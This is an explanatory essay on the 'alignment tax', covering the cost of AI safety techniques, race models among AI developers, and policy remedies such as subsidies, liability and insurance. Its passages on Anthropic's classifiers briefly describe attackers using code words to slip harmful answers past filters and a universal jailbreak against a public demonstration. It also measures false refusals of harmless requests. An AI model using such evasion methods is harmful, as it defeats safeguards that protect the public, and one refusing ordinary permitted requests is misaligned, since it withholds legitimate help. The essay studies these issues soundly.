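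Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He used it for the tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists an early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), as further reading on the term.

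Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to bear it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it. In the five-developer game, the side payment to the holdout was an example of the first, and research that cut the holdout's cost from 60 to 45 was an example of the second.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes of the tax. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so a developer must choose between deploying an unaligned system and deploying none.

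### Measuring the tax

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) splits the cost into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. Leike worked at OpenAI at the time, and many of his examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow instructions.

The performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Test scores can show this loss, but Leike prefers to convert it into computing. Suppose a safer model gives slightly worse answers, but gets back to the old standard if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It then needs twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only for a tenth of its tasks, it writes three extra answers a tenth of the time, which makes the tax 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but this counts the answer the model would have written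 anyway.)

This conversion doesn't work when a model wrongly refuses a request, since the model may refuse every time. It makes sense to measure false refusals separately, as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses with the safeguard but answers without it. Someone has to judge which requests are harmless, so the figure depends partly on their standards.

The development tax covers researchers' time, computing for training, and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size, which makes it proportionally larger for smaller developers. A safeguard that costs $5 million to build adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 25% to the cost of a $20 million one.

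When one developer discovers a technique and others copy it, it helps to split the development tax again. The original research belongs to the discovery stage, and the other developers don't have to repeat it. Their engineering work starts from the published method and includes fitting it to their models, testing it and maintaining it. Working hours would be a reasonable measure of this work, but developers rarely publish them.

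The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a base model (the model produced by the first large training run) and having a version safe enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike was writing, OpenAI could do it in three by reusing code and data. Extra staff can shorten the delay only to a point, because many steps have to happen in order. For instance, people have to rate some answers before the team can train a model on those ratings.

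AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides competitiveness in almost the same way, into performance, cost and date. A technique can do well on one and badly on another. AI Impacts judges that training advanced AIs to have human values would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would probably take longer to get working than other proposals.

### Early losses and a partial repair

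InstructGPT was an early example of a performance tax. As Leike recounts, the first version did worse than the original model on some standard question-answering and translation tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss, but not all, by mixing text from the original training run into the later training that taught the model to follow instructions.

The repair required more computing to train on the extra text. Developers can often reduce one alignment tax this way, by increasing another, so a small loss in performance doesn't by itself show that a technique has a low alignment tax overall.

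### Two generations of filters

The best figures on the drawbacks of a safeguard in commercial use come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the first usable version needed 23.7% more computing and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been zero.

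Cunningham and colleagues then changed the design in three steps. First, they replaced the separate filters for prompts and answers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. This catches attackers who tell the model to use code words, which look innocent in the answer alone. But filtering the answers this way required a larger model, which raised the cost by half.

Second, they put a smaller filter in front of the large one. The small filter checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large filter. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm sends the conversation to the large filter instead of blocking it.

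Third, they replaced the small filter with a linear probe. As a model writes, it calculates many thousands of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already calculated the internal numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate model would need about 8 billion. The large filter now checks only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags, and the system combines their two scores.

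| Design | Computing for the filters (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 19 | 730 |
| One filter for prompt and answer together | 150 | 9 | 380 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 9 | 360 |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 5 | 500 |

The last design costs about 29 times less than the original. The paper's headline figure of 40-fold compares it with the second design, which cost more than the original. If the original filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as they did in early 2025, the new ones would add about 0.8%. Part of the saving came from switching the large filter to a newer model and making the software more efficient, which alone cut that filter's cost by about two thirds.

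False refusals improved much less. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests. Their new design refuses 0.05%, a reduction of about a third, though it refuses more than either of the intermediate designs. They also compare the 0.05% with an earlier figure of 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. These figures include requests that deserved a refusal, so the rate of false refusals is lower.

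However, a low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few customers. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did. If scientists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of their requests. A chemistry company might find that intolerable even if other customers never noticed the filter.

The evidence that the cheaper design is also safer is weaker than the evidence that it uses less computing. The weakness rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and the designs didn't all protect the same model. But nothing in the results suggests that Anthropic saved money by accepting weaker protection.

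The new design may be harder to copy, though. A probe relies on the internal numbers of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for every model it wants to protect. The design therefore reduces running costs but adds engineering work.

Testing also took a lot of labour. After the 3,000-plus hours of attacks on the 2025 prototype, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a public demonstration and more than 1,700 hours attacking the final 2026 design. In total, this is about four years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic also paid $55,000 in prizes for the public demonstration, which one team broke with a universal jailbreak. Another developer could skip the designs that Anthropic abandoned, but it would still need to test its own version.

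### Training for safety without losing other skills

Filters leave the model unchanged, but retraining a model to be safer can damage its other abilities, because the same weights are used for many tasks. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this damage by restricting which changes the training can make.

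In a toy example, a tiny part of a model multiplies two input numbers by the weights 2 and 3 and adds the results. In ordinary tasks the second number is always 0, so the input $(x, 0)$ gives $2x$. A harmful request has the input $(1, 1)$, which gives 5, and safety training must raise this output to make the model refuse.

Ordinary training might change the weights by −1 and +4, to 1 and 7. The harmful request now gives 8, but every ordinary task gives $x$ instead of $2x$, so the model gets worse at them. Niu and colleagues' method would discard the −1 and keep the +4, making the weights 2 and 7. The harmful request then gives 9, and ordinary tasks still give $2x$.

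In general, if $W$ is a table of weights, $K$ contains the inputs from ordinary tasks, and $\Delta$ is the change from safety training, the method requires $\Delta K = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

so ordinary tasks produce the same outputs as before. The changes that meet this condition form the "null space" in the method's name. To find them, Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and coding through the model. At each step of the safety training, they removed the part of the change that would affect these inputs. Real inputs are never exactly zero in any direction, so the method ignores very small effects and the protection is only approximate.

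The method was tested on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of its scores on seven tests of ability fell by more than a tenth of a point. Llama's rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and its largest loss in ability was 2.9 points, on a test of following instructions.

Some older methods that Niu and colleagues ran for comparison did far worse. One cut Qwen's score on school mathematics problems by 24 points, and another did the same to Llama. BFPO, also an older method, raised both models' mathematics scores, but it left Qwen giving harmful answers to 11.3% of the HarmBench requests, so its lower tax has to be weighed against a much smaller gain in safety.

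The null-space method protects only abilities that resemble its examples. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because fewer changes remained that would leave that ability intact. A developer that wants to protect hundreds of different skills might therefore face the old trade-off again. The main results also leave out false refusals. The models still followed ordinary instructions well, but harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

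Papers on other methods also report small losses of ability. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing its weights. They designed the adjustment to be nearly zero for harmless requests and to push the model towards refusing malicious ones, and they report no loss of general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding examples of well-behaved AI to the first training run lowered the average score across seven ability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

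### When safety pays for itself

Leike argues that the performance tax on InstructGPT was negative for most uses. Base models are awkward to use because they continue text instead of helping the user. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a base model of similar size. In one comparison, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 130 times larger.

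Businesses may also pay for fewer mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

$$a + \frac{b}{n^\beta}$$

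where $n$ is the effective number of examples used for safety training and $b/n^\beta$ is the cost that more training can avoid. If $\beta = 0.5$, quadrupling the examples halves the avoidable cost. The first examples are therefore easily worth buying, but eventually another one costs more than it saves.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because the firms' fees don't pass on the full value of its work. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra investment in safety never makes the model less useful. The result explains why a company would pay to prevent accidents that hurt its own business, but it doesn't show that all safety is free.

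Whether a technique is worth adopting depends heavily on who benefits from it. A travel agency wants a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't invent legal advice, but it gains almost nothing from a filter against chemical weapons. Leike's comparison also leaves out the drawbacks of content restrictions. He notes that the cautious safeguards on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. A negative tax on helpfulness training is therefore poor evidence that misuse safeguards will benefit the companies that adopt them, and a single holdout matters most for misuse safeguards.

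### Why future techniques could cost more

Most of these figures come from people presenting their own techniques. A developer that tries ten methods and publishes only the two least burdensome will make safety look less burdensome than it is. It has no obligation to publish a method that reduced its model's ability by a fifth.

This bias matters less for adoption than one might expect, because when several techniques prevent the same harm, developers need only bear the cost of the cheapest good one. The average cost of the failed attempts belongs to the discovery stage. But the bias matters a great deal for predicting the cost of preventing harms that no published technique can yet prevent.

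More capable models could also need different techniques. Leike warned that OpenAI's improvement from nine months to three didn't show how long future models would take. The method depended on people judging a model's answers, and at some point models will do work that people struggle to judge. Developers would then need AI systems to help judge that work, and the infrastructure to do this well didn't exist in 2022. Niu and colleagues' results have a similar limitation, since their models were far smaller than the leading ones.

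AI could also reduce the development tax. Anthropic says that its model Claude, working autonomously, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, without making them less capable. This is encouraging for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but less informative about failures that people would struggle to notice.

Leike points out that a large performance tax may be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research, since they don't have to win customers. Suppose the research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget if an unaligned AI did it. A 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, which a developer could still afford. So a technique that is too expensive for a commercial product might still be good enough for the discovery stage. Even in research, though, the cost would build up if the tax grew with each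 generation of models.

### What falling costs do to adoption

In the original five-developer game, adopting is worth 50 on average if all the others adopt too. At a cost of $c$, a developer should therefore adopt if it thinks each of the others will do so with a probability $p$ such that

$$p > \left(\frac{c}{50}\right)^{1/4}$$

At a cost of 10, a developer has to be 67% sure that each of the others will adopt the technique. If the whole cost fell by 96.5%, as the computing cost of Anthropic's filters did, it would be 0.35, and the developer would need to be only 29% sure. But if computing is half the cost and the rest stays the same, the total falls only to about 5.2, and the developer still needs to be 57% sure. The required confidence varies with the fourth root of the total cost, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve it.

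The effect on a holdout can be larger. If computing makes up half of the earlier holdout's cost of 60, and that half falls by 96.5%, the holdout's total cost drops to about 31. It will now adopt without a side payment if it is at least 89% sure that each of the others will adopt.

A lower adoption cost helps the discoverer less than it helps the others, because the discoverer also has to recover the 30 it spends on research. Even if adoption were free, the discoverer would search only if it were at least 88% sure that each of the others would adopt, compared with about 95% when adoption costs 10. Lower costs help the discoverer mainly by making the others more likely to adopt.

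For accident risks, where partial adoption helps, a modest reduction in cost can be enough to secure adoption. In the earlier example, cutting the cost from 12 to 8 would lead everyone to adopt the technique, when previously no one would.

Under the minimum rule, making a technique cheaper doesn't remove the need for developers to trust each other as long as adoption still costs something. A developer that expects another to refuse also expects to lose money by adopting, even if the loss is only 0.35. If the technique saves a developer more than it costs, the developer gains by adopting it regardless of what the others do. A small reduction that brings the net cost below zero can therefore achieve more than a large one that leaves it slightly above zero.

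## Whether a competing developer will pay that cost

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year to run and delays its next model by a month, during which rivals take $50 million of its business. The safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but only 2% of that harm, or $20 million, would have fallen on the developer. So the developer gives up $70 million to avoid a $20 million loss. Society gets the full $1 billion benefit for about $20 million, because the $50 million of lost business goes to other developers.

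The five-developer game left those customers out. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early account of why they matter. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue, and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Making a product safe also takes time, and a slower company may lose a first-mover advantage, such as getting scarce researchers or data before its rivals do. But they concede that late arrivals often do better, since they can copy the leader's research. If that holds for AI, delay hurts a company less than most race models assume.

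### A race with one winner

This literature began with the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

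Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all the teams choose the same $s$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ wins more often, by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Each extra win is worth $se$, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The two effects balance when

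$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger $\mu$ increases it, because skipping precautions then gains little compared with being good at building AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$:

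| What each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge makes things worse because teams can then see when the race is close. When $e = 1$, a leader that knows it is only 0.2 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.2. A leader that is 1 ahead can be completely safe.

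In this model, the world gets whatever level of safety the winner chose, rather than the minimum, sum or maximum across teams. A careful team that loses protects nobody. This holds only if there is one decisive winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies how decisive the race is and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a larger chance of victory.

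### When two firms hold each other back

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises steadily whatever the firms do. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold.

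Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Racing instead of pacing therefore adds 15 percentage points a year to a firm's own growth and takes 10 from its rival's. If both race, each gains only 5. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's results become:

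- With a risk below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing, because each does better when both race than when both pace.
- With a risk between 5% and 15%, either pacing or racing can last. Both firms prefer pacing, but one that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.
- With a risk above 15%, pacing can last and unconditional racing can't. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

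The middle range resembles the adoption stage under the minimum rule, where developers adopt if they trust each other and refuse if they don't. Better safety research widens the range where restraint is possible. If safety advanced at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the two boundaries would fall to 2% and 6%. But nobody in the model has to pay for that research, so the model represents waiting for a discovery better than it represents making one.

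In the middle range, a threat can sustain restraint. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if it catches the other racing. This works less well when firms develop models in secret. In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys. A firm can then race unseen for the whole delay and keep the lead it builds. In the example, with a disaster risk of 6% a year and a discount rate of 12%, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about 17 months. With a risk of 10%, the limit is nearly eight years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

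Fudenberg and Koh find that firms need to see each other's progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that seeing it is dangerous. The findings differ because of whether firms can respond to what they see. When firms choose only once, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners, but when they interact repeatedly, it also lets each firm check that the other is keeping to their agreement.

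Tan (2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether danger makes firms careful. Suppose the first of two companies to deploy an AI gains 100 if it works, and the other gains nothing. Whichever one deploys, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 1000 = -120$, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. Each company therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Deploying first is better by 80 however large the loss from a disaster, because both options carry the same expected loss.

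In Tan's model, each company assumes that its rival will go ahead if it waits, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that slows down can find that its rival slows down too. Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, and a company in such a race may well be right to expect no restraint from anyone else. But Tan's result then depends on that expectation, and a company that persuaded its rival to hold back could avoid that result.

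### Three laboratories and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each pressure contributes. In the paper's model, three laboratories each choose once what share of their computing to spend on making AI systems more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If none occurs, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

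A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard of catastrophe by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much the prize depends on speed, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main case this is $3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\%$, or about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three together, they would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.25%. The common rule makes them count all of the danger instead of a third of it, and nobody loses ground in the contest for the prize.

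In this case the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose the value of $\kappa$ that makes laboratories race that fast. So the model doesn't show that real companies are racing this hard. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the prize explains less of the difference.

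One laboratory can't do much alone. If it slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula, the laboratory's own chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes would. The laboratories in Gan's paper can't watch a rival and respond, so they can't reward restraint. The two papers also measure danger differently. For Fudenberg and Koh, it depends only on the most capable model, so a leader that pauses stops the danger from growing until its rival catches up. Gan adds up the danger from every laboratory, and each controls only a third of the total.

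Gan's other remedy is for every laboratory to publish its capability research immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. In practice, publication takes time and laboratories would withhold some findings. Gan also considers only the risks of accidents and loss of control, but publishing capability research could make misuse easier.

### When accidents hurt the company itself

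In Tsoy's model, competition has nearly the opposite effect on travel agencies, which tend to spend more on safety than is best for their industry. The supplier of their language model first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies add training of their own before competing for customers. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals and can take business from them.

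Tsoy's model and the race models give different results because they differ in who is harmed. In Tsoy's model, an accident hurts only the agency that causes it, but in the race models a catastrophe hurts every developer, so preventing a catastrophe gives a developer no advantage over its rivals. Even for ordinary accidents, Tsoy finds that tougher competition can reduce total spending on safety, because firms then have less profit to protect.

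### Spending safety on speed

Risk compensation can cancel out the benefit of a safety breakthrough even after every developer has adopted it, because developers may respond to the extra safety by releasing more powerful models sooner.

Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model of this problem. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), introduces the model with a scenario in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every relevant company and government. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* adds that several years later, the systems that companies deploy may be just as risky as before.

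For example, suppose a developer's first release in a year is worth $19 million to it, the second $18 million, the third $17 million, and so on. Each release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $1 billion, so the expected loss from each release is $10 million. The developer stops after 10 releases because an eleventh would be worth only $9 million. On average, it causes 0.1 accidents a year.

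A new technique halves the danger of each release. If the developer still made 10 releases, it would cause 0.05 accidents a year instead of 0.1. But because the expected loss per release falls to $5 million, the developer makes 15 releases and causes 0.075 accidents a year, so half of the safety gain is lost.

Rivals can use up the other half of the safety gain, because they also have the technique and their extra releases draw customers away from the developer. Suppose each of the developer's own releases is then worth $5 million more to it, because each one keeps customers who would otherwise leave. The developer now makes 20 releases a year and causes 0.1 accidents a year, which is the same accident rate as before the discovery. Someone who counted only how many developers had adopted the technique would miss this and report complete success.

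If the developer bore all the harm from its accidents, 15 releases could be a sensible use of a safer technology. But if each accident also costs the public $20 billion, the five extra releases, worth $35 million to the developer, cost the public $500 million on average.

This also weakens the incentive to make discoveries. In the original five-developer game, a working technique was worth 100 to each developer if all of them adopted it. Suppose faster deployment cancels half of that benefit, and the extra releases only move customers from one developer to another. Adopting is then worth $0.5 \times 50 - 10 = 15$ on average, which is less than the discoverer's research cost of 30, so nobody does the research.

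In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories didn't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of their computing that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, too, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. These percentages come from an invented scenario, so the loss at real companies might be far larger or smaller. Whatever its size, a limit on speed would prevent it, unlike a duty to adopt the technique.

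### Subsidies, liability and insurance

Governments could subsidise the computing power that safety work needs. Gan notes that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied computing prices and safety subsidies in 2023. Such a subsidy is hard to restrict to safety because the same chips also serve capability work. If a developer spends 90% of its computing on capability and a government gives it another $100 million worth with no conditions, it may well spend $90 million of that on capability too.

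Even a gift that the developer can use only for safety may replace money it would have spent anyway. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, if firms want safety training equivalent to 100 examples and their supplier provides the equivalent of 30, they pay for only 70 themselves. The total rises only if the supplier provides more than 100.

A subsidy on each additional example avoids this problem. Suppose quadrupling the number of examples halves avoidable accidents, as in the earlier illustration of Tsoy's model. If a government pays half the price of each example, firms already buying examples use 59% more, and avoidable accidents fall by about a fifth. Doubling the penalty for accidents has the same effect at no cost to the government, but it reduces the firms' profits and could discourage them from using AI at all.

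Penalties could also change the outcome of Tan's race. In the example, a company gained 80 by deploying before its rival. If it alone had to pay a further 400 whenever its AI caused a disaster, the 20% chance of paying would cancel that gain. (In Tan's full model, the liability has to equal the total harm to both players.) Tan also suggests sharing the prize. If the winner had to give half of it to the loser, neither would gain by being first.

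Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a technique that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. The public would save $5 billion a year on average. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so adopting the technique would save it only $50 million a year, and it doesn't adopt.

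Compulsory insurance could help. If the law required $50 billion of cover, and an insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the technique would cut the developer's premium from $500 million to $250 million, enough to make it worth adopting. The developer would also pay the premium every year, whether or not a catastrophe happened, so a chief executive who thinks the risk is negligible would still have a reason to reduce it.

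However, an insured company has less reason to be careful, unless the insurer offsets this by checking on it, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough of this to reduce harm overall. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that protected companies only from lawsuits.

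Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than a developer's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those catastrophes. But he doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to develop by itself. He recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, which would encourage the largest developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. They would be paying for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to watch each other. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through a company they own alone.

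Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though the company didn't fund the research. The proposal also requires someone to price a catastrophe that has never happened. If the insurer can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, it will charge both the same, and the safe one will save nothing on premiums by adopting a safety technique.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, the company no longer commits to pausing unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

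The argument for such a condition is that a laboratory that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Gan reports this objection from inside the industry, citing Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among others. The argument is strong in Gan's figures, where the laboratory that slowed down alone gave up nearly all of its chance at the prize and the world still faced a 57% chance of catastrophe. Askell and colleagues likewise say that cooperation is easier when a developer's losses are limited if others don't cooperate in return.

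But the condition is not met when a pause would matter most. If several leading companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would pause even if they all had Anthropic's policy. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race. Pausing is a disadvantage even with a clear lead. In Gan's main case, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and a year's pause would reduce that to 33%. A company could therefore find reasons to call almost any lead too small. A lone pause still reduced the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, although this was only 27% of the common rule's benefit.

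A promise to pause if the other leading developers did so would also protect Anthropic from being left behind and give those developers a reason to pause. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain restraint in much the same way. They report that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI firms, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in the lead.

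## How others can tell whether a claimed breakthrough works

When a laboratory announces a new safety technique, other developers have to judge whether it works before they spend money on it. The laboratory ran the experiments, including any that went badly, but the other developers see only what it chose to publish. The laboratory also gains from being believed, because a reputation for safety attracts customers, staff and research grants. It may keep much of that gain even if the technique turns out to be useless.

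Researchers can make a false claim honestly, because they tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind while building it. If it stops those attacks, they may conclude that it works.

In the five-developer game, every developer knew that the technique had a probability $q = 0.5$ of working. Real developers have to estimate $q$ from test results.

### How much a passed test proves

Suppose 20% of announced techniques work, and a test passes 90% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. Out of 100 techniques, 18 of the 20 working ones pass, and so do 24 of the 80 that don't work. A technique that passes therefore has a 43% chance of working (18 out of 42), which is more than double the initial 20% but still less than even.

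Further tests are easier to handle as odds. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass if it works})}{P(\text{pass if it does not})}$$

The odds start at 1 to 4, and each pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Two passes make them 9 to 4, which is a 69% chance, and three make them 27 to 4, or 87%.

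This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a bad technique that passed the first is no more likely than any other bad technique to pass the second. Two tests that use the same list of known attacks aren't independent, because a technique that blocks everything on the list will pass both. If 80% of the bad techniques and 95% of the good ones that passed the first test also pass the second, passing the second raises the chance that a technique works from 43% to only 47%.

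Selective reporting is worse. A bad technique has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. If a discoverer reports only one pass, a reader who knows that five tests were run should raise their estimate that the technique works from 20% to just 23%.

Making the test stricter can help more than repeating it. If only 5% of bad techniques passed instead of 30%, the chance that a technique works after passing once would rise from 43% to 82%. If all good techniques passed instead of 90%, that chance would rise only from 43% to 45%.

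In the five-developer game, these differences can affect who adopts. The table uses the same figures as before, with an adoption cost of 60 for the holdout and 10 for each other developer.

| Evidence | Chance that the technique works | Holdout's average gain from joining the others | How sure another developer must be that each of the rest will adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | −40 | 84% |
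| One pass | 43% | −17 | 70% |
| Two passes, shared flaw | 47% | −13 | 68% |
| Two independent passes | 69% | 9 | 62% |
| Three independent passes | 87% | 27 | 58% |

After the breakthrough passes two independent tests, the developer that was holding out joins without a side payment. Better evidence also lets the other developers rely less on trust, though only gradually.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

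Much of the evidence on how often claimed breakthroughs fail comes from defences against deliberate attacks, because an outsider can show that a defence fails by breaking it. An early example concerns image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. Someone can fool them by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed that its defence held up even against an attacker with full access to the classifier.

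Seven of the nine defenses relied on an effect that made standard attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and the seventh partly, without assuming a stronger attacker than the original papers. They also listed five warning signs of the effect, but cautioned that the list might not catch every case.

Other researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that some defences rely on gradient obfuscation without showing the signs. Because many researchers used this unreliable test, which began as a warning about bad tests, their results shared the same flaw.

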